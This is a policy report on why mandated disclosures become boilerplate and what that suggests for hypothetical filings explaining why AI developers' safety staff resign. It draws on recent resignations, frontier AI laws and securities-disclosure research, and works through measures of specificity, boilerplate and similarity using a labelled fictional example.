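# Why mandated disclosures drift into boilerplate and what that predicts for AI exit filings

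## What is said today when AI safety staff leave

A mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give others specified information, usually in writing. Food makers must list ingredients, and companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks of investing in them. Duties to explain something are harder to regulate than duties to give a number or a name, which an outsider can check, because a company can comply in full with an explanation that tells the reader almost nothing. If a developer of advanced AI had to file a statement explaining why a safety researcher left, what would that statement say in five years' time?

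The worry is boilerplate, which is wording so standard that it would read the same whatever the facts were. "She left to pursue other opportunities" is boilerplate because a company could write it about a researcher who found a better-paid job or one who resigned over a cancelled safety test. In this report, an exit filing is a hypothetical mandatory statement, made when a member of an AI developer's safety staff leaves, explaining why they left. Safety staff are employees whose job is to assess, reduce or oversee serious risks from the developer's AI systems.

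Much of the evidence on how required explanations change over time comes from American securities law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes and enforces disclosure rules for public companies, whose shares anyone can buy. Its Regulation S-K sets out what the non-financial parts of their filings must contain. Public companies must also file a short report called Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after any of a list of events, such as a change of auditor. The list already includes the departure of directors and certain senior officers, but a researcher or the head of a research team is ordinarily neither. The SEC publishes all these filings, so researchers can compare decades of them. The rules do not cover every AI developer. Anthropic became subject to them with its prospectus and share sale in the autumn of 2026, but OpenAI was still preparing its own offering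 that September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

### Accounts that leavers chose to give

People who leave technology companies usually write very little about it. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) describes the usual farewell as "vanilla", with the person saying they are starting a "new chapter" or are "grateful for the journey". Several people who left AI developers between 2024 and 2026 wrote much more, and most of what the public knows about why safety staff leave comes from their accounts.

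Jan Leike set the pattern when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the company had more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other parts of the company.

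A leaver's reasons can also become public months after the departure, and they need not concern safety in the narrow sense. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years as a researcher, and the New York Times published his account that October. According to Fortune (2024), he had concluded that OpenAI was breaking copyright law by the way it trained its models, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT did more harm than good.

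Two people who resigned in the same week of February 2026 both wrote at length about leaving, but only one gave a reason that an outsider could use. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February. He had joined in August 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, which worked on reducing the misuse of AI systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. In a two-page, footnoted letter posted on X, he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, AI among them, and wrote of pressures "to set aside what matters most". He did not specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, so a reader cannot tell which decision, product or policy at Anthropic he objected to, or whether he objected to a particular one at all.

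Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the same day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she was a research scientist who had spent two years guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models. Two days later she published a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." The mistake she meant was introducing ads into ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising revenue would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She did not object to advertising itself, since models are expensive to run. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI says it will label ads and that they will not influence the chatbot's answers.

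Hitzig's account gives a decision, a date, a mechanism and a prediction, so anyone can later check whether OpenAI has kept its rules on advertising. Sharma's letter offers nothing comparable to check, though colleagues who knew his work may well have understood more from it than the public could. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* drew the same contrast at the time. The contrast matters for anyone drafting a rule because it shows that a statement of reasons can be vague even without a company lawyer's involvement. Someone who is free to write anything, and who plainly wants to alarm readers, may still leave out the one fact that would help them.

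### Jacob Coxon and the replies to him

The most widely read resignation came from someone outside the safety teams. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, initially at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to behave as responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, a distinction that much of the coverage lost.

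Resigning probably cost Coxon money, which adds weight to his account, but he had seen little of Anthropic. He told the news site Axios that he had left two months before his stock options vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, cites the Daily Caller for a start date in July 2026, which would mean he stayed a little over two months at most. The same post also gives a figure of four months, and critics put it at six weeks.

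Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Individual employees responded at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

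The companies said less in reply. paddo reports that Anthropic gave CBS a statement about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's statement, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Within one week, the same employer produced a frank account from its alignment lead, a partial endorsement from its chief executive and standard wording from its press office. An exit filing would be an official company statement, so it would be closest to the press office's wording. Hubinger's reply was informative because he wrote it himself and included a number. A rule addressed to the company cannot compel that sort of candour, and might even discourage it if lawyers worried that an employee's post contradicted the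 filing.

Coxon worked on pretraining, which aims to make models more capable, so a duty covering only safety staff, as defined above, would not have required a filing about his departure. A drafter could widen the definition to cover all technical staff, but the developer would then have to file many statements about people who left for ordinary reasons, and the few that mattered would be harder to find.

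### Exits without an account

Chloé Bakalar's departure from OpenAI shows what the public learns when someone leaves without publishing their reasons. Bakalar, the company's head of ethics, joined in August 2025 from Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. She worked on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. She left at the end of July 2026. The Financial Times reported the news on 10 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline describes the exit as quiet.

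A person familiar with Chloé Bakalar's role as OpenAI's head of ethics told the Financial Times that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no plans to replace her directly (Ramesh, 2026, *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*). OpenAI's spokesperson thanked her for her contributions and said that AI ethics at the company does not belong to one person or team, and that several research teams build ethical considerations into their work on models.

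This reply is the nearest thing available to a draft exit filing. The spokesperson could have issued the same words if Bakalar had left over a product dispute, gone back to a university, or lost her post because OpenAI abolished it. The reply expresses gratitude and describes how the company organises its work, but gives no reason for the departure. That makes it boilerplate by the definition given earlier, and OpenAI produced it with no legal duty to say anything. The one informative detail, that the company did not intend to replace her, came from an unnamed source.

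The reply also suggests how a developer might argue about whose departure counts. If ethics belongs to no individual, a company can say that no individual's departure affects it. It is also debatable whether a head of ethics is "safety staff", since some of Bakalar's subjects, such as machine consciousness, are some distance from serious risk as most laws define it.

When staff leave without explanation, outsiders have to guess why. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's Safety Systems team, had announced his own departure in July. Joshua Achiam also left that summer. He had led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it in February, and then became the company's "chief futurist". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* listed the three exits together, but warned that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence connecting them. People also leave for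 money, family, health or boredom. Outsiders can't distinguish a cluster of protests from ordinary turnover by the dates alone, and a useful exit filing would have to let them do so.

In other cases the two sides give different reasons. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. It is not publicly known whether those objections contributed to her dismissal. A filing written by the company alone would record the company's version, and readers might trust that version more than they should because the law required the filing.

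The people who chose to publish detailed accounts are a small and probably unrepresentative share of those who left. Their letters show that some safety staff leave over disagreements about risk, but not what fraction do.

### What contracts allow leavers to say

Some staff stay quiet after leaving because they signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company, even truthfully. A confidentiality clause protects particular information, such as the design of an unreleased model. Someone bound only by confidentiality may still say that management ignored safety warnings, as long as they keep the details private, but a non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism too.

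In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers contained such a clause, with no end date, and forbade departing staff to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For long-serving staff, that could be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, had refused to sign and expected to lose his stake.

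Altman apologised for the equity provision and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

Anthropic had used similar terms more narrowly, in some severance agreements it negotiated with departing staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, after users there raised the matter. He wrote that the routine use of such terms conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had begun removing them from its standard agreements. He added that former staff who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

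Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon all wrote after these changes, but the changes may not explain their openness. Leike posted his criticism in the same week as the Vox report, before OpenAI had altered anything, so the contracts never stopped everyone from speaking. They may have mattered more to people with less fame and fewer savings. Despite the two companies' promises, a developer can still offer a departing employee money in a settlement that binds both sides to silence, and OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses left such agreements in force. Any rule that asked departing employees to confirm or correct the company's statement would therefore need to override these clauses, or the people with the most to add would be unable to reply.

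### What four frontier AI regimes require

A duty to explain departures would most naturally appear in one of the four sets of rules for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

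The three state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of the obligations apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, with some exceptions. The table is based on a summary that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, updated in July 2026.

| Regime | Who receives reports of serious incidents | Deadline | Where staff can take concerns with legal protection |
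|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to act |
| New York RAISE Act | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | As in SB 53, in METR's summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency management agency; possibly the press and public |
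| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Competent authorities |

All four regimes also require developers to write down how they manage severe risks. The state laws require large developers to publish this document, called a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit checks whether the developer followed its stated procedures, not whether its models are safe.

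None of the duties that METR lists in these regimes requires a developer to say why a staff member left. The incident rules cover events involving a model, such as the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a death after loss of control. They do not cover a resignation, even if the person left because they expected such an event.

The Code of Practice comes closest to covering departures, because it requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk adequate human, financial and computing resources. If half of a safety team resigned, the European AI Office could reasonably ask whether the remaining staff were still adequate. But that question would be about headcount and skills, so the developer could answer it without discussing why anyone left.

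The whistleblower rules can cover an employee's reasons for leaving, but only when the employee acts first, and they mostly lead to a private report. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the central provision of SB 53. A developer may not adopt any policy or contract that stops a "covered employee" (one responsible for assessing or managing risk) from disclosing certain information to the listed recipients, and may not retaliate against an employee who does so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one of death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Large developers must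 also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who raised a concern a monthly update on the investigation.

California's list of recipients does not include newspapers or social networks. The provision therefore overrides a non-disparagement clause when a safety researcher goes to the Attorney General, but by its own terms it does not protect a researcher who publishes an essay. Illinois's SB 315 may go further. It amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act. Because the amendment names no permitted recipient, METR thinks it may cover disclosure to the press or the public.

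Most of the known departures don't meet these tests. Hitzig complained about advertising and the use of private confidences, which fall far short of the 50-death threshold. Sharma managed risk and would probably have counted as a covered employee, but his public letter identified no specific danger. Coxon alleged danger on the largest scale, but a pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee. He would then have had to rely on the wider California rule that protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, and his posts accused the companies of recklessness without alleging that they had broken a law. These laws protect Bakalar if she chooses to report something that qualifies, but otherwise they add nothing to what OpenAI's spokesperson said.

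## How to measure whether a filing says anything

OpenAI's reply about Chloé Bakalar is easy to recognise as boilerplate, but a regulator holding several hundred exit filings would need tests that give the same result whoever applies them. Length and the number of times a filing mentions a subject are both poor tests. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports in the UK, cites research on more than 30,000 US filings in which mentions of AI risk grew steeply while discussion of how to reduce it stayed generic.

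Researchers in accounting and finance have developed four better measures. The first three are how specific the text is, how much of it is stock phrases, and how closely it follows the filer's previous text. These rely on counting words, so anyone can work them out by hand on a short text. The fourth is whether the statement helps a reader predict later events.

Suppose that a safety researcher called Mara Lind leaves an AI developer after a dispute about testing. (All the names here are fictional.) The developer could file a standard statement of 40 words:

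> Mara Lind has left the company to pursue other opportunities. We thank her for her many contributions and wish her well in her future endeavours. Safety remains a core priority, and our work in this area will continue without interruption.

Or it could file a specific one of the same length:

> Mara Lind resigned on 3 March 2027. On 12 February she objected to releasing Model K before the Dunmore Institute finished its biosecurity tests. Chief executive Paul Reyes approved the release on 20 February, when 60 percent of the tests were complete.

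### Names and figures

Specificity is how much of a text consists of names, numbers, dates and places that tie it to one case. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures it by counting seven kinds of entity: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates.

Specificity = number of entities ÷ total number of words

Their software finds the entities automatically and counts a multi-word name as one entity. The standard statement contains one entity, Mara Lind, so it scores 1 ÷ 40, or 25 per 1,000 words. The specific statement contains seven: two people, three dates, the Dunmore Institute and "60 percent". It scores 7 ÷ 40, or 175 per 1,000. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) reports a median of about 51 per 1,000 in nearly 76,000 annual reports that US companies filed between 1996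 and 2013. Scores for very short texts are unstable, since one extra name in 40 words adds 25 points.

The count correlates only moderately with human judgement. Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate the specificity of 95 risk factor texts, and the correlation between the students' ratings and the software's scores was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Some of the gap probably comes from useful details that fall outside the seven categories. "Model K" is a product name, so it adds nothing to the score, although a regulator would want to know it more than almost anything else in the statement. Irrelevant details count as much as relevant ones. "Mara Lind joined our Leeds office on 4 May 2024 and left on 3 March 2027" has four entities in 16 words, or 250 per 1,000. It scores higher than the specific statement but gives no reason for the departure. The software also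 doesn't check whether the details are true.

### Phrases that many filers use

Boilerplate is easier to detect when you compare filers with each other. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) did this in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, using annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the US. They looked for four-word phrases that appeared in at least 60 percent of a country's reports, then counted the words in every sentence containing one.

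Boilerplate share = words in sentences with a common phrase ÷ total number of words

Scoring Lind's statement therefore requires comparing it with other filings. Suppose developers make 100 exit filings in a year, and "to pursue other opportunities" appears in 72 of them and "remains a core priority" in 64. The first and third sentences of the standard statement contain these phrases and have 10 and 15 words, so its boilerplate share is 25 of 40 words, or 62.5 percent. The specific statement contains no common phrase, so its share is zero.

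The middle sentence of the standard statement is as formulaic as the others, but it doesn't count because its pronouns vary. If 38 filings contain "thank her for her" and 41 contain "thank him for his", neither phrase reaches the threshold of 60, even though 79 filings express the same sentiment. Software could avoid this by treating all pronouns as one word.

The choice of threshold matters even more, and scores from different versions of the measure are not comparable. Dyer and colleagues required a phrase to appear in 75 percent of companies' reports for the year, and found that the median US annual report was 29 percent boilerplate. Under their rule, the standard statement about Lind would score zero, because its most common phrase appears in only 72 percent of filings. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026), a study of Japanese companies, uses eight-word phrases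 that appear in at least 30 percent of a year's filings.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence also set an upper limit, excluding phrases found in more than 80 percent of a country's reports, because most were harmless connecting words, such as "as a result of", or wording that the law required. But if "to pursue other opportunities" spread from 72 exit filings to 85, the limit would exclude it too. The boilerplate share of Lind's statement would then fall from 62.5 to 37.5 percent, even though filings had become more alike. A regulator could avoid this by dropping the limit and listing the required phrases by hand.

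A company can also write something empty in its own words. "Mara has chosen a different path" would score zero for boilerplate if no other company used it. Generative AI makes this easy, since a language model can reword a stock sentence many times without adding a fact. The AI Risk Observatory cites a related concern from Chiu (2025) that companies may use such tools to write their narrative disclosures.

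### The filer's previous statement

A company's earlier filings provide another comparison. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, studied the section of the annual report in which managers discuss the company's results. They reasoned that if a business has changed a great deal and this text has not, the text is probably uninformative. To measure how much the text had changed, they used cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

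Cosine similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in each text. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) uses this measure and three others, of which Jaccard similarity is the easiest to calculate by hand. It ignores how many times a word appears in a text.

Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either text

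Their example starts with "We expect demand to increase". Adding "worldwide" before "demand" gives a second sentence that shares five of the pair's six distinct words with the original, for a Jaccard score of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two of eight with the original, for a score of 0.25. The cosine scores are 0.91 and 0.40.

Suppose Lind's employer had filed an exit statement six months earlier about a man called Tom Reed, identical to her standard statement except for the name and pronouns. Lind's standard statement has 35 distinct words and Reed's has 36. They share 32 of the 39 words that appear in either statement, so their Jaccard similarity is 32 ÷ 39, or 0.82. The specific statement has 36 distinct words and shares only "to" and "the" with Reed's, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 70, or 0.03.

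| Measure | Standard statement | Specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| Entities per 1,000 words | 25 | 175 |
| Boilerplate share (60 percent threshold) | 62.5% | 0% |
| Jaccard similarity to the Reed filing | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Cosine similarity to the Reed filing | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The similarity scores understate how alike the two standard statements are. Replacing six words would turn one into the other, but their cosine score is only 0.73, mainly because "her" appears four times in one and never in the other.

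High similarity is also harder to interpret in exit filings than in annual reports. An annual report describes the same company every year, so much of last year's text may still be accurate. Dyer and colleagues found that in the median report, about two-thirds of the words were in sentences that shared an eight-word phrase with the company's previous report. Exit filings describe different people, and a similarity score can't show whether two filings are nearly identical because the company uses a template or because two researchers left for the same reason.

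If a regulator graded each filing with a language model instead of counting words, the grades would depend on the model. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) documents that different language models score identical text differently, so a regulator that switched models could mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in the filings.

### What changed wording predicted

Cohen and colleagues used similarity scores to test whether changes in wording predict a company's later performance. They took the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014, compared each with the company's report from a year earlier, and sorted the companies into fifths by similarity. An investor who bought shares in the fifth that had changed their text least, and bet against the fifth that had changed it most, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month beyond what standard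 models of risk explain. When they compared only the risk factors sections, the figure reached 1.88 points, though they describe their section-by-section results as suggestive. Companies that changed their wording more also tended to have lower profits afterwards and were more likely to go bankrupt.

Share prices barely moved when the reports came out. The main example is the medical company Baxter. Its report for 2008 said that "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. The next year's report, filed on 23 February 2010, changed this to "substantial additional charges", including write-downs, and added a passage on closer scrutiny by government agencies. The share price did not react. In late April and early May, the New York Times reported tighter federal rules on such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's. The shares fell more than 20 percent in the two weeks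 around the articles.

Brown and Tucker found that share prices reacted less and less to changes in managers' discussion of results, and took this as a sign that the text was becoming less useful. Cohen and colleagues found no reaction around the filing date, but the changes still predicted what happened to companies months later. They argue that investors rarely compare one year's text with the last. In support, they found that the effect was weaker for companies where more investors had downloaded both years' reports. On this evidence, readers' lack of interest does not prove that a disclosure is empty, because it can contain useful information that most of them overlook.

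The advantage may not last. Cohen pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *A key to the markets?* that no rule limits the length of these reports, so companies facing more attentive investors can add or rearrange text.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures a statement's predictive value. It is how many times more often the statement appears when a problem exists than when none does.

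Likelihood ratio = share of problem cases with the statement ÷ share of other cases with the statement

In a hypothetical year, 100 safety staff leave AI developers, and in 25 of those cases a serious safety problem at the developer later comes to light. The phrase "to pursue other opportunities" appears in 18 of those 25 filings and in 54 of the other 75. Both shares are 72 percent, so their ratio is 1. A reader who put the chance of a problem at 25 percent before seeing this phrase in a filing should still put it at 25 percent afterwards.

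Suppose instead that the form allows the sentence "The employee disagreed with a decision about safety testing", and that it appears in 10 of the 25 problem cases and 3 of the other 75. That is 40 percent of the problem cases and 4 percent of the others, a ratio of 10. Multiplying the initial odds of a problem, 1 to 3, by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 3, or a probability of 77 percent. The absence of the sentence is less informative. It is missing from 15 problem cases and 72 others, so its absence lowers the probability only from 25 to 17 percent.

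Only 13 of the 100 filings contain the sentence about disagreement, so it would not count as boilerplate, but it would score badly on specificity and similarity. It contains no names, dates or figures, and a company that used it twice would have two filings with a similarity of 1. It is still informative because companies rarely file it when nothing is wrong. Dyer and colleagues note that standard wording may make unusual disclosures easier to spot.

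The sentence about Lind's dates at the Leeds office, by contrast, is the most specific text in the example, but it would have a ratio of 1 because every company could file something like it about every leaver, whether or not there was a problem. Predictive value should therefore decide whether an exit filing is working. The word counts are useful mainly as early warnings, because they are available at once, while evidence on later events takes years. Dyer and colleagues say they did not test whether the features they measured made reports more informative.

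In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) used language models to classify climate statements by 828 US-listed companies. Larger companies and those with higher emissions disclosed more commitments and actions, so a reader who took a long list of commitments as a sign of low emissions would often have been wrong.

The likelihood ratio's worst problem is that it is unstable in small samples. If the sentence about disagreement had appeared in 5 of the 75 other cases instead of 3, the ratio would have been 6 instead of 10. Few developers would lose enough safety staff in a year for anyone to estimate a separate ratio for each company. Researchers have been able to run forecasting tests on the reasons companies give for dismissing auditors because they have decades of those filings.

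Filing can also distort the ratio in either direction. If a disagreement filing prompts the developer to fix its testing, the problem never comes to light and the filing looks like a false alarm. If the filing prompts journalists to investigate, they will find problems that they would have missed at a company that filed nothing unusual, and the ratio will be too high.

### How readers respond to specific wording

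Even an informative statement is of little use if readers ignore it. In experiments, specific wording changes people's judgements only in some conditions, and not always in the same direction.

In one online experiment, 170 people standing in for amateur investors read about a fictional travel company. Some saw a specific warning about competition, which named two rivals and mentioned that a competitor had begun advertising on television. Others saw a general warning about competitors with more money. Among participants who had first read a magazine extract about fierce competition among online travel agencies, the specific warning made people less willing to invest than the general one did. Among the rest, the wording made no detectable difference. All the participants then learned that the company had lost market share. Those who had read the general warning were more surprised and thought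 the managers less credible.

The difference between informed and uninformed readers may be smaller than it looks. The analysis left out 25 people who didn't mention competition when asked what the extract was about. Only people who had seen the extract could fail this check, so the informed group probably ended up with more careful readers. Still, background knowledge plausibly matters. A regulator who already knew Model K's testing schedule would learn more from Lind's specific statement than a member of the public would.

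Readers' reactions also depend on what the details describe. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, a set of controlled experiments published in *Management Science*, found that specific wording about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, apparently because the risk seemed easier to understand. Specific wording about the consequences made them less willing. If exit filings work the same way, precise detail about how a dispute arose might reassure readers, while precise detail about what could go wrong would alarm them, even if both described the same dispute.

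Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fruitless effort?*, tested how amateur investors respond to what companies write about managing their risks. The investors saw either no such text, a generic version or a specific one. The specific version led to more favourable judgements than no text, while the generic version had almost no effect. A second experiment showed that the specific version's greater length did not explain the result.

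These experiments measured how people judged a company, not whether their judgments were correct. A developer could therefore benefit from filling an exit filing with precise details of its safety procedures, even if those details had nothing to do with why the person left.

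## Why required statements converge on standard wording

Companies use boilerplate in disclosures because a standard sentence is usually safer or cheaper than an informative one, both for them and for their lawyers. When the disclosure is about a departure, standard wording sometimes also suits the person leaving. No disclosure rule calls for boilerplate, and the SEC has told companies for years to avoid it.

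### Frank statements create legal risk

Mara Lind's employer could file a specific statement or a standard one. A plaintiff's lawyer could learn from the specific statement who objected to Model K's release and who approved it before the tests were complete. If the model later caused harm, the company would already have published evidence against itself. The standard statement may mislead readers, but a plaintiff who wanted to prove that would first have to learn about the dispute from someone else.

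The best evidence that courts reward vagueness comes from risk factors, the section of a company's filings that describes the main risks of investing in it. These warnings can protect a company against lawsuits over failed forecasts if a judge finds them adequate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, compared judges' rulings in 144 lawsuits with the wording of the companies' annual reports. Judges were 13.7 percent less likely to rule warnings inadequate when the text was at the 75th percentile of vagueness rather than the 25th, and 7.6 percent less likely when it was at the 75th percentile of length rather than the 25th. Their most common reason for finding warnings inadequate was that the company had left out an important risk, and a vague warning covers more risks than a precise one.

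The effect came mainly from leaving out the names of people, organisations and places, which are among the details an exit filing most needs. This is a correlation, and the vaguer texts may have been better in ways the study did not measure. A vague warning can also cover an event nobody foresaw, but an exit filing describes a resignation that has already happened, so the only legal advantage of vagueness is that it creates less evidence.

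In principle, courts do not accept vague warnings. The law firm Katten's note *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* treats it as settled that warnings that would fit any company give too little protection. Copying may also hurt the companies that do it. In *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, McClane (2019) studied the prospectuses that companies publish when they first sell shares to the public, and found that more boilerplate was associated with more litigation and with money lost at listing. McClane's explanation is that some companies will accept these consequences to obscure sensitive information or to skip some of the fact-checking.

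McClane counted text copied from earlier deals, while Cazier and colleagues looked at judges' rulings and found the clearest effect for missing names and figures, with no significant link to wording shared with other companies. Leaving out details therefore seems to help a company in court, but using the same wording as other companies does not, so lawyers copy for other reasons.

### Lawyers reuse text that has already passed

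A lawyer drafting Lind's statement would probably start by looking at what other developers had filed. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, attribute this habit to two benefits, learning and network externalities. Lawyers learn from a term's past use, because earlier users have tested its meaning and found its flaws. They also gain if others keep using it, because each new ruling on the wording helps everyone who shares it. A phrase therefore becomes more attractive as more companies adopt it, even if a different phrase would give readers more information.

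*Disclosure Crowdsourcing by Lawyers* (2020) found that before a company's initial public offering, its lawyers' use of other companies' filings began to rise about ten weeks before they submitted their own first draft to the SEC. A later version of the study, by Drake, McMullin and colleagues (2026), links the lawyers' research to a more efficient SEC review and to text that companies were less likely to revise afterwards. Consulting other filings can evidently improve a document as well as make its wording more generic.

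Auditors and judges also push companies toward standard wording. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of clients' risk factors and the SEC's questions about them, which it uses to estimate how likely a new text is to draw a question. Lawyers have a strong reason to keep approved wording, because in one lawsuit a federal court accepted a company's warnings on the grounds that they were "virtually identical" to wording an appeals court had approved.

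Olshan's *Eye-Opening Study on the Use of Boilerplate in IPO Prospectuses*, a law firm's summary of McClane's work, reports that between 1996 and 2015 the average prospectus shared about 47 percent of its content with recent ones from the same industry. Even new subjects acquire standard wording quickly. When Covid-19 arrived, companies had no tested language for it, so they copied the first companies to write about it. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard found this "follow the leader" pattern in the reports of 3,000 companies from 2020 to 2023, according to Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*.

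Standard wording can also outlast any reason for it. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott drew on more than 200 interviews to find out why a clause about ranking creditors equally stayed in government bond contracts after a Belgian court had interpreted it in an unwelcome way. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the lawyers who drafted these contracts could not coherently explain what the clause was for. The book's title comes from a lawyer who said his firm's software let a junior colleague produce a contract in three and a half minutes. An exit statement should be easier to change than a bond contract because no lender has to accept the new wording, but someone still has to want to change it if the software already contains a sentence that nobody has challenged.

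Some researchers think this reuse does more good than harm. In *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tucker, Smelcer and Xia report that about 80 percent of the strategy and risk text in 23,828 mutual fund prospectuses from 2011 to 2022 came from the previous year's version. The funds that changed their strategy text most also made the largest changes to their holdings. Funds took on the expense of rewriting when the old text no longer described what they were doing, so readers could concentrate on the changes. That works because a fund's holdings are public, and an outdated description would soon conflict with them. People outside an AI developer have no similar public record against which to check the reasons given for a resignation.

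### The rule supplies the answer

Suppose a rule requires a developer to state "whether the departure resulted from a disagreement about the safety of the company's models". The easiest answer is "The departure did not result from a disagreement about the safety of the company's models." A lawyer has good reason to repeat the rule's words, because a paraphrase might omit something the rule requires. Repeating them also lets the company rely on a narrow reading. For example, if an employee left because the company ignored her safety objection, the company could say that the departure resulted from her frustration, not from the disagreement.

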